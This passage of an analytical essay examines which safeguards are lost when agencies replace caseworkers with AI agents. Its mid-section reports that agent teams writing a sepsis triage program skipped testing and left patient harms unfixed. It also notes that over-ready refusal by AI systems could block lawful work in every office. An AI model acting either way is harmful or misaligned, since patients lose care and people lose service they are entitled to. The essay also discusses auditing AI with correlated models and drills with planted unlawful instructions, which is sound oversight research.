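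Beginners may react differently. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found that doctors who had trained with the software later scored better on quality measures than those who had trained without it. But the study included only six doctors, so one or two gifted trainees could account for the result.

*From Future of Work to Future of Workers* (Ehsan, McNutt and colleagues, 2026) follows the first year of an AI system that drafts radiation treatment plans for cancer patients. The 42 participants worked at a five-site hospital group. Planning became 15 percent faster, the plans scored better on the usual measures, and the staff felt more confident. A few months later, some of them began to worry. One specialist said, "My intuition is rusting," and admitted to approving plans too quickly.

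Nobody tested these specialists without the system, so the study records their impressions of their skill, which can be badly wrong. *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility* (Rohde, 2026) cites a 2025 trial in which experienced programmers believed AI tools had sped them up, when they had actually taken 19 percent longer. The tools have improved a great deal since then, but the trial is still a reason not to rely on people's assessments of their own performance. The radiation specialists could have lost more or less skill than they thought.

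Rohde's paper has no new data but describes how the loss could grow. An organisation sees good output, concludes that it needs fewer skilled people, and stops hiring beginners. The senior staff can still step in when something breaks, which hides the loss. When they retire, nobody has had enough practice to replace them. The organisation could then reinstall its old software in an afternoon but would need years to train new experts.

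### Many people and many copies

An organisation with several people at each stage also gets several judgements, which may not all be wrong in the same way. Suppose an unlawful order fails if any one of ten officials refuses to cooperate. The table compares ten officials who decide independently with ten copies of one AI model that always decide alike.

| Chance that each one refuses | Ten independent officials stop the order | Ten identical copies stop the order |
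|---|---|---|
| 10% | 65% | 10% |
| 50% | 99.9% | 50% |
| 99% | Almost 100% | 99% |

Ten rather timid officials are a better check than ten copies of a moderately principled model. If the model refuses 99 percent of the time, the copies' lack of independence matters little. Real officials are only partly independent, since they fear the same boss and watch the same news, so they fall somewhere between the two columns.

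Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, measured how much AI models err together. They had ten copies of a small open model bet on the answers to questions with two options each. If *N* forecasters make errors with an average correlation of ρ, then:

- effective number of independent forecasters = *N* / (1 + (*N* − 1) × ρ)

The measured correlation between the ten copies was 0.70, which made them equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters. They would have been equivalent to ten if the correlation were 0, and to one if it were 1. Adding more copies barely helps, because the equivalent number can never exceed 1/ρ, where ρ is the correlation. As a group, the ten copies chose the right answer 67.6 percent of the time, no better than a single copy's 70.2 percent.

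Preference optimisation, a training stage that pushes a model towards answers people prefer, seems to be part of the cause. In one family of models, the correlation rose from 0.56 before this stage to 0.80 after it. Using models from different families lowered the correlation to 0.40, which makes ten of them equivalent to about 2.2 independent forecasters.

These figures come from small models and from questions about common misconceptions, which people also tend to get wrong together. Begin and colleagues did not test a group of people for comparison, so nobody can say how much independence an office loses when it replaces ten employees with ten copies of a model.

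Larger models also seem to make correlated errors. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) cites findings that models from different companies choose the same wrong answer more often than they would by chance. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions.

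The second result is weaker than it looks. The study measured each error as the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for every model. Two forecasters who answered "50 percent" to every question would have perfectly correlated errors without sharing any mistaken belief. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) makes the related point that the amount of excess agreement researchers find can change drastically with the baseline they choose.

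### Nobody's job

Models can also fail as a team in ways they don't fail alone. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, asked Anthropic's Claude models to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95 percent of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average. It could not do both, so the models had to choose between them. Either a single agent wrote the whole program, or a manager agent divided the work among eight others.

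With Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, the teams' programs had a sepsis detection rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's programs. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and about 1 point for Sonnet 4.6. On another task, building a news recommender that was supposed to avoid misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of any model, at 3 points. A good record on one task, or from a model working alone, is therefore weak evidence of how a team will behave on another task.

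Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program, to notice that it would harm patients, and to fix it if they did notice. When the researchers adjusted for these behaviours, the average gap shrank from 24 points to 4. But they observed the behaviours instead of assigning them, so something else could have caused both the behaviours and the gap. For the recommender, the behaviours consistently explained part of the gap in only one of the five models.

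Having the agents review each other's work did not reliably help, and neither did a group chat. The best remedy was to make one agent responsible for the safety of the whole program, with power to change any part of it, and to have the manager write down the safety requirements first.

The study compared AI teams with single AI agents, not with people. Human groups have the same weakness, which psychologists have studied since the 1960s, so a team of people might have done no better. The result matters most when an organisation takes a case that one person was responsible for, such as a clerk handling an order from start to finish, and splits the work among several agents. That person may have been the only one who looked at the whole case.

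### Would people let it happen?

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that gradual scenarios such as the one by Kulveit and colleagues describe how each loss of influence leads to the next but leave out people's reactions that would slow the process, such as strikes, new parties and revolts. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and in 2023 Hollywood writers went on strike partly to win limits on AI. Jedlička also doubts that every country would follow the same path, because the European Union, China and the United States have very different institutions.

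The objection is a good reason to doubt that the outcome is inevitable, but a weaker reason to expect that people will prevent it. Jedlička concedes that the direct effects of machine-breaking were often short-lived. Strikes also work because employers need the strikers. If people resist while employers and governments still depend on them, they have a good chance of changing the result. But they may not see what they are losing until later, and they are unlikely to protest the loss of a safeguard they haven't noticed.

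If some governments automate their offices years before others, researchers will also have a comparison group, which they now lack.

### The harm that discretion does

Officials who are free to refuse bad orders can also refuse good ones. Before the Voting Rights Act, many registrars in the American South used their discretion to turn away Black voters. Rozenshtein acknowledges that software could treat identical cases identically and avoid the "arbitrary disparities" of human judgement.

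Human discretion softens harsh laws. Rozenshtein argues that Congress set severe penalties assuming prosecutors would mainly pursue serious cases. A system that detected and punished every minor violation would make the same laws much harsher without any vote to change them.

The calculation should also include wrongful refusals, which the example of the clerk who might stop a $100 million unlawful payment left out. If the clerk refuses the unlawful payment with probability *p*, the benefit is $500,000 × *p* a year. If the clerk also wrongly holds up 50 proper payments a year, at a cost of $500 each, that adds $25,000 a year in costs. Replacing the clerk would then save $65,000 a year instead of $40,000, and the clerk is worth keeping only if *p* is above 13 percent. At the lowest estimate of *p*, 10 percent, the decision changes from keeping the clerk to replacing the clerk.

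### AI systems that refuse

An organisation could build refusal into the software instead of keeping people only because they can refuse. *Liberty by Design* would require government AI systems to reject unconstitutional orders, as soldiers and officials must. Forethought describes a broader proposal, law-following AI, which means training systems used in government to obey the law and not merely their instructions. Forethought also suggests logging everything such systems do and automatically reporting suspicious behaviour to an oversight body.

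An automated system that can refuse unlawful orders could be a better safeguard than the clerk it replaces. A clerk's refusals usually leave no record, but the system could log each refusal so that examiners could see how often the safeguard was needed. Examiners could also test the system with hundreds of unlawful orders in a week, which they could not do to a clerk without the clerk noticing. A clerk may also risk losing a pension by objecting, a risk that would not apply to the system.

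The proposal has serious difficulties, though. Forethought lists open questions, including which laws a system should follow and how it should judge whether an action is likely to break one. A system that refuses too readily could block lawful work in every office at once. Secrecy rules might also keep outsiders from examining the systems that most need it, such as those in armies and intelligence agencies.

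*Liberty by Design* suggests having several independently built AI systems audit one another, so that auditing fails only if they all fail at once, which is much less likely if their errors are independent. Begin and colleagues found a correlation of 0.40 between model families. At that level, even an unlimited number of auditors would be equivalent to only 2.5 independent ones. That correlation was measured on quiz questions, so designers would have to measure how often the auditors miss the same violation.

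Whoever controls an AI system may be able to retrain it. In a short story in *Liberty by Design*, a general complains that an AI system keeps refusing orders as unethical, and a handful of engineers remove its ethical limits without telling anyone else. An employer who wants a compliant clerk, by contrast, has to dismiss the old one and find another, and either may tell others. A rule that AI systems must refuse unlawful orders therefore also has to specify who may change the systems and ensure that someone outside the organisation finds out about any change.

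## Applying the methods before an AI deployment

A hypothetical benefits agency plans to replace its 800 caseworkers, spread over 40 local offices, with AI agents. In tests, the AI agents decided claims more accurately than the caseworkers, and in minutes instead of weeks. Nobody has tested the other things that caseworkers do.

The agency sends a reviewer to spend a few weeks in the offices, and the reviewer comes back with a list.

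| What caseworkers do besides deciding claims | Probable kind of safeguard | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Review one another's decisions | Masked, because claimants can also appeal | Remove it in a model |
| Phone claimants about missing documents before payments stop | By-product, perhaps load-bearing | Change some offices before others |
| Notice signs of violence or neglect at interviews | By-product | Change some offices before others |
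| Query or refuse unlawful instructions | By-product and standby | Plant unlawful instructions in drills |
| Make a large abuse hard to hide, because hundreds of people would know | By-product and standby | Study past cases |
| Sign a paper register for every file | Probably idle | Ask who reads the register |

Watching caseworkers will not reveal how claimants would behave without them. In an experiment reported in *When an AI Judges Your Work* (2026), people paid to write image captions knew whether a person or an AI system would grade them. Those with an AI grader wrote captions that were longer but worse for their length, and were nearly twice as likely to use outside tools. Benefit claimants have different motives, but the reviewer should add a row for the care people take when they expect a person to read their form.

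### Modelling the reviews

Suppose caseworkers make 5,000 wrong decisions a year. A second caseworker misses 10 percent of these, and appeals miss 20 percent of the errors that remain. The AI agents would make only 3,000 wrong decisions, but a second copy of the same model would miss 60 percent of them, because it tends to make the same mistakes.

| Who decides and who reviews | Wrong at first | Wrong after review | Wrong after appeals |
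|---|---|---|---|
| Caseworker, then caseworker | 5,000 | 500 | 100 |
| AI agent, then caseworker | 3,000 | 300 | 60 |
| AI agent, then the same model | 3,000 | 1,800 | 360 |
| The same, with no caseworkers to explain how to appeal | 3,000 | 1,800 | 900 |

The last row assumes that appeals would miss half the errors if nobody helped claimants file. More accurate agents could therefore leave nine times as many people with a wrong decision. The agency can calculate this before it changes anything. It can then measure the most important figure, how often the agent and its reviewer miss the same error.

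Models of whole institutions are less dependable. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) used a language model to simulate AI companies and their evaluators, then removed one part at a time. Removing incident reports increased one company's market share in every run. Removing the regulator or the press had effects that were small or changed direction between repeated runs, so the researchers drew no conclusion about either.

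### Changing some offices first

A staggered rollout works well for detecting errors that happen every day. The agency draws lots to decide which ten offices change first, and compares them with the other 30. If caseworkers' phone calls save 4 percent of renewals, and each office handles 5,000 renewals a year, the first ten offices should wrongly drop about 2,000 people in a year, which would be hard to miss. But if each office's caseworkers spot one case of violence a year, the trial would involve only about ten cases, too few to stand out in hospital or police records. The agency would do better to give that duty to somebody else than to wait for proof.

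Indiana did a similar rollout, though not as an experiment. In October 2007 it began moving welfare claims from local caseworkers to websites and call centres run by IBM. The system reached 59 of the state's 92 counties in three waves before Indiana halted the expansion in January 2009. Wu and Meyer (2023), in *Certification and Recertification in Welfare Programs*, compared those counties with the others, excluding the two most populous. A year after the change, enrolment had fallen by 15 percent for food assistance, 24 percent for cash assistance and 4 percent for Medicaid, which pays medical costs.

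Local caseworkers had guided the same families through the whole process. Callers to the new system reached a different operator each time, and rejection notices didn't say what was wrong with the application. The people who dropped out at renewal tended to be needier, while the people the system deterred from enrolling tended to be less needy. An agency that tracked only the average income of its recipients could miss both effects.

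The study can't separate the loss of caseworkers from the faults of their replacement, which left tens of thousands of calls unanswered. AI agents would answer every call, though they might not notice why a claimant had stopped calling. Enrolment figures also leave out some of what caseworkers did. *caseworkers vs computers* (Eubanks, 2013) quotes an Indiana legislator who said that caseworkers "try to understand the root causes of problems people are facing".

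Staggering the change did little to protect people in Indiana. The second wave came five months after the first, and the third only two months later, but most recipients renewed every six to twelve months. So the state expanded the system before it could see what happened to many people at renewal. The hypothetical agency should wait at least a year between waves and decide beforehand what result would make it stop the rollout.

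The British government's *Guidance on the Impact Evaluation of AI Interventions*, updated in July 2025, recommends much of this. It suggests randomising who gets an AI system or when they get it, and recording exactly how the old process works before replacing it. It also suggests a "pre-mortem", in which participants assume the project has failed and propose reasons. But it says few such evaluations exist.

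Companies can run similar comparisons. *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* (2025) used difference-in-differences to study an AI writing tool on a petition website, comparing the United States, Britain and Canada with Australia. The tool changed how people wrote their petitions but not how the petitions fared, so judging it by the text alone would have overstated its effect.

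### Drills and archives

A staggered rollout is unlikely to include an unlawful order to cut off thousands of claimants, so the agency has to simulate such an order. It sends planted instructions through the usual channels to a copy of the payment system, so that no real claimant loses money. Some instructions are blatantly unlawful. Others look like routine rule changes, or arrive in pieces so that no single agent sees the whole order.

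If the AI agents refuse all of 300 such instructions, the rule of three puts their failure rate on instructions of that kind at no more than about 1 percent. The agency also needs to run a drill with the caseworkers before they leave, so that it has something to compare the agents with. Caseworkers would soon hear about the drill, so each office might be able to take part only once. If 30 out of 40 caseworkers query the instruction, their refusal rate is 75 percent, plus or minus about 13 percentage points.

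The agents' higher refusal rate would not be conclusive, because copies of one model are less independent than hundreds of caseworkers. The model may also change. Caputo proposes a "material-model-change trigger", which would require a new legal process when an update in effect amends the rule an AI system applies. The agency could rerun its drills after each such update.

Many agencies would keep some caseworkers to check the AI agents' decisions, and testing these reviewers calls for a different drill. *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026) reports that people who relied on systems that gave direct answers became worse at detecting even obvious errors. It recommends testing whether staff can still catch failures after repeated exposure. The agency could slip 50 wrong decisions into the reviewers' work in the first month and another 50 a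 year later. If the reviewers catch 40 the first time and 20 the second, they have become a much weaker safeguard even though they are still in place.

Like any staged failure, a drill doesn't show how often real unlawful instructions arrive or what a determined government would do next, so the agency also needs historical evidence. Its own archives may contain withdrawn orders, lawyers' objections and staff complaints. Suppose a historian finds two unlawful instructions in 40 years, both of which caseworkers stopped. The best estimate is one every 20 years, but two events are compatible with a yearly chance from about 0.6 to 18 percent. Some refusals will also have left no record. Evidence from other institutions helps, especially in judging whether refusals stopped the abuse or only delayed it.

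### When testing pays

Testing costs money, and delay keeps claimants waiting. Let:

- *p* be the chance that the check is load-bearing
- *L* be the total loss from removing it if it is, after subtracting any savings
- *r* be the share of that loss that testing would avert
- *C* be the cost of testing and delay
- *f* be the chance that testing wrongly finds an idle check to be load-bearing
- *B* be the benefit the agency would then forgo by keeping it

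Testing is better than deploying without it if:

- *p* × *r* × *L* > *C* + (1 − *p*) × *f* × *B*

Suppose *p* is 5 percent, *L* is $500 million, *r* is 60 percent, *f* is 20 percent and *B* is $20 million. Testing would reduce the expected loss by $15 million, while false alarms would cost $3.8 million. Testing therefore pays if it costs less than about $11 million.

This rule assumes that the agency would deploy if it did not test. If it would instead keep the caseworkers, testing is useful because it might allow a deployment. Testing is then worth at most (1 − *p*) × (1 − *f*) × *B* − *p* × (1 − *r*) × *L*.

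| Chance that the check is load-bearing | Most worth paying if the agency would otherwise deploy | Most worth paying if it would otherwise keep the caseworkers |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | Nothing | $13.8 million |
| 2% | $2.1 million | $11.7 million |
| 5% | $11.2 million | $5.2 million |
| 10% | $26.4 million | Nothing |

When *p* is 10 percent, the test isn't good enough to justify deploying, because it would still let through 40 percent of a very large expected loss. When *p* is 1 percent, false alarms cost more than the test saves. An agency that would otherwise choose the better default should pay no more than the smaller figure in each row. That figure peaks at about $7.7 million when *p* is just under 4 percent, where the two defaults are equally good and the agency has no reason to prefer either.

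Irreversibility matters mainly because it increases *L*. Suppose the $500 million loss is $100 million a year for the five years it would take to hire and train new caseworkers. If the agency could bring back its former caseworkers within a year, *L* would be $100 million and testing would avert only $3 million of expected loss. That is less than the cost of false alarms, so even free testing would not pay.

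The agency can also pay to make the deployment easier to reverse. If keeping five offices fully staffed cost an extra $10 million over five years and shortened the recovery to one year, it would reduce the expected loss by 5 percent of $400 million, or $20 million. That would be worth the cost for an agency that intended to deploy without testing.

Rehiring caseworkers may not undo all the harm, however. Indiana ended its IBM contract in December 2009 and moved eligibility decisions back to local offices. Wu and Meyer found that Medicaid enrolment in the affected counties was still 2 percent lower four years later. On a much larger scale, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) argue in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that delegating decisions to AI permanently disempowers people only if they also lose any realistic way to restore human influence.

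### Bans and outages

If people already depend on AI, researchers can study what happens when they lose it. Italy banned ChatGPT for four weeks in 2023, while France and Portugal did not. *Beyond Code* (Bonabi, Bana and colleagues, 2025) compared 88,022 software developers in the three countries. The Italians' output fell 6.4 percent during the ban, and their use of new programming languages fell 8.4 percent. An earlier study compared the four days before the ban with the four days after it began and found no significant overall effect on output. An agency that switched off its AI agents for a few days could miss slower effects in the same way.

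The choice of outcome matters too. In June 2026 an American export control order withdrew the AI model Claude Fable 5 for 19 days. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (Hua, 2026) followed 297 developers who had been using it and had to switch, mostly to a model with lower test scores. Access to Fable 5 raised the share of their code changes that were merged into a project within a week by only 1.4 percentage points, with a range from −1.4 to 4.3. But that share was already above 90 percent, so a better model could not have raised it much.

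Merging can be a safeguard, because it gives a second person a chance to reject bad code. In Hua's sample of 2,019 changes, authors merged 95 percent themselves, and nobody else approved 90 percent. Many of these developers were working on their own projects, so there may have been no second person. A reviewer who counted the merging step in the flowchart as a human check would usually have been wrong.

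Researchers can also randomly assign people to go without AI. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026), researchers paid 625 American ChatGPT users to stop using AI, some for a day and others for two weeks. Those who stopped for longer became less lonely and had more contact with people, although 84 percent of participants used ChatGPT mostly for productivity. Asking another person for help may have had an unnoticed social benefit. All the participants were willing to stop for $40 a week, so the result may not apply to people who depend on AI more heavily.

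These studies show what changes when AI becomes unavailable, which may differ from what was lost when it was introduced. If the agency's AI agents fail for a day in 2030, the caseworkers who once phoned claimants will not return for that day.

### What official assessments ask

OMB, the White House budget office, issued a memo in April 2025 that requires federal agencies to complete an impact assessment before deploying any "high-impact" AI. The term covers systems whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety, so the requirement would probably apply to the benefits agency. Friedler and Selbst (2026), in *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda*, recount that the Biden administration had also set minimum practices for agencies to follow before using AI.

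The memo requires an agency to describe the system's purpose and expected benefit "as compared to existing agency processes", and to document the quality of the data and the possible effects on privacy, civil rights and civil liberties. The comparison is the natural place to list what caseworkers do besides deciding claims. But the memo's examples for that part are costs, customer experience and expected positive outcomes, so an agency could easily complete it without mentioning any safeguards that would be lost.

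Small, short pilots are exempt from the minimum practices if the agency's chief AI officer approves them. The exemption makes experimenting easier, but a pilot is also the agency's best chance to record what caseworkers do while most of them are still there.

The Government of Canada uses a questionnaire called the Algorithmic Impact Assessment. Its *Text changes to the Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (2025) has sections on the reasons for automation, the algorithm, the decision, the data and procedural fairness, but none of the 13 section headings refers to what the old process protected. In one completed form, from the government's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results*, officials were asked what improvements they expected from a system that sorts unemployment insurance cases. They answered that it should reduce a backlog and ease officers' workload. A form could just as easily include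 the question "What harms does the present process prevent, apart from those it was designed to prevent, and how do you know?"

Tests of the software alone can't answer that question. *Reality Check* (2025) argues that conventional evaluations capture first-order effects, such as whether an answer is accurate, but not the longer-term consequences of real-world use. Even the first-order results may not hold in practice. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* describes a sepsis prediction tool that seemed highly accurate in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals.

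### Who should have to prove what

If the agency may deploy unless somebody proves that caseworkers are load-bearing, it will usually deploy, because claimants and caseworkers can't run trials or see the records. But if the agency must first prove that nothing important will be lost, it may never deploy, because nobody can prove that a list of functions is complete. Neither default is right for every case, since with the figures above, deploying without a test would lose $6 million on average compared with keeping the caseworkers if *p* is 5 percent, but gain $9.6 million if *p* is 2 percent.

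There are good reasons to put most of the burden on the agency. It controls the offices and the data, it gets the savings, and other people suffer if it is wrong. But keeping caseworkers also harms people, because their mistakes and delays leave some claimants without money. Those claimants can't show that an AI agent would have paid them. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) criticise those who treat existing professions and processes as fixed, citing resistance to self-driving cars that are safer than human drivers.

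It seems fairer to divide the work. The agency should list what caseworkers do, record how well they do it, and run any trial that passes the cost test. Anyone who says caseworkers serve another load-bearing function should offer a hypothesis specific enough to check, as in functional tracing, but shouldn't have to prove it. The more serious and less reversible the predicted harm, the less evidence they should need to make the agency investigate.

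Courts could encourage this. Caputo proposes that they defer to agencies that have audited their AI systems against set standards, rather than to agencies' general expertise. Agencies would keep a dossier on each system's purpose, evaluation, monitoring and versions. The proposed dossier covers only the AI system, so it would need a section on whatever the system replaced. Someone independent should also check the tests, because an agency that wants to deploy has a reason to design easy ones.

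### Checks that disappear together

Even a careful assessment can fail if other organisations are removing checks at the same time. Suppose that, without any checks, 10,000 claimants a year would wrongly lose their benefits. Five checks can catch these errors: caseworkers, the agency's reviewers, a legal advice charity, an appeals tribunal and the state auditor. Each misses 20 percent of the errors that reach it, independently of the others, so about 3 people a year still wrongly lose their benefits.

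Each organisation now plans to replace its staff with AI and assesses the worst case, in which its own check stops working. With the other four checks still in place, there would be 16 victims, an increase of about 13. The increases in the five assessments add up to 64 extra victims, but if all five checks fail, there would be almost 10,000. Each assessment is correct as long as the other four checks keep working, just as removing either of two barriers looks tolerable while the other remains.

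This can happen even if all five checks stay in place. If all five organisations buy the same model, the errors that one check misses may get past the others too. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) calls such results "diffusion effects" and points out that nobody can predict them by studying the model alone.

American federal agencies reported 3,611 uses of AI in their 2025 inventory, 445 of them high-impact. Caputo notes that the government has at the same time been cutting its expert staff and making some career officials easier to dismiss. An assessment of the AI systems alone would miss these changes, even though they could remove officials it counts as backups. The problem extends beyond government. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) warn in *Load-Bearing* that AI is becoming integral to American critical infrastructure faster than anyone can guard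 against the risks.

Existing rules mostly cover one system or one event at a time. *Position* (2026), a paper on AI and the environment, cites reviews that found a lack of methods for anticipating indirect and cumulative effects. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) points out that California's AI safety law, SB 53, has no provision for adding up related incidents. European rules for financial firms require this when computer incidents share a root cause. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) calls for evaluators to study patterns of use over time, because harm can build up without any single clearly harmful event.

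Adding up incidents helps only after the harm has begun. To catch it earlier, a government could organise some assessments by harm instead of by system. For example, one official would be responsible for wrongful loss of benefits and would keep a list of every check against it, whoever runs it. Organisations would tell that official before replacing a check. The official would then recalculate the risk as if every planned replacement had already failed, and could ask some organisations to delay theirs. The federal inventory would be a useful starting point, but it lists uses of AI, so somebody would have to add what each use displaced.

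### Preparing for losses that nobody predicted

The official's list will still be incomplete, so the agency also needs protection that doesn't depend on knowing which safeguard it has lost. It could keep paying claimants while they appeal, maintain a walk-in office in each region, and make sure staff can process urgent claims without the AI agents. Any of these could help a claimant who loses money because of a software fault, an unlawful order or the loss of a helpful phone call.

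Kapoor and colleagues want resilience of this kind to become central to managing AI risks and call it the most neglected part of the current effort. They also see institutions as an important source of stability, but one that needs serious reform. Their approach suits hidden safeguards because preparing for recovery requires less foresight than predicting each failure. Another essay, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, presents resilience as an alternative to drastic measures such as restricting what AI companies can release.

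Resilience can't replace the search for hidden safeguards, because recovery measures work only if somebody notices the harm. A claimant who gives up after a confusing letter may never appeal or visit an office. Recovery measures also come too late for someone who dies after losing medical cover. Prediction is most useful for harms that would go unnoticed or can't be reversed, so the agency should spend most of its testing budget on those.

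Resilience measures are themselves standby safeguards. After ten years without a failure, a manager looking for savings will see walk-in offices with few visitors and staff who practise a procedure they have never used. The agency should write down now what each measure is for, and run part of the service without the AI agents for a few days every year. The drill would keep staff in practice and give the manager better evidence of whether the measures are needed than the lack of failures does.
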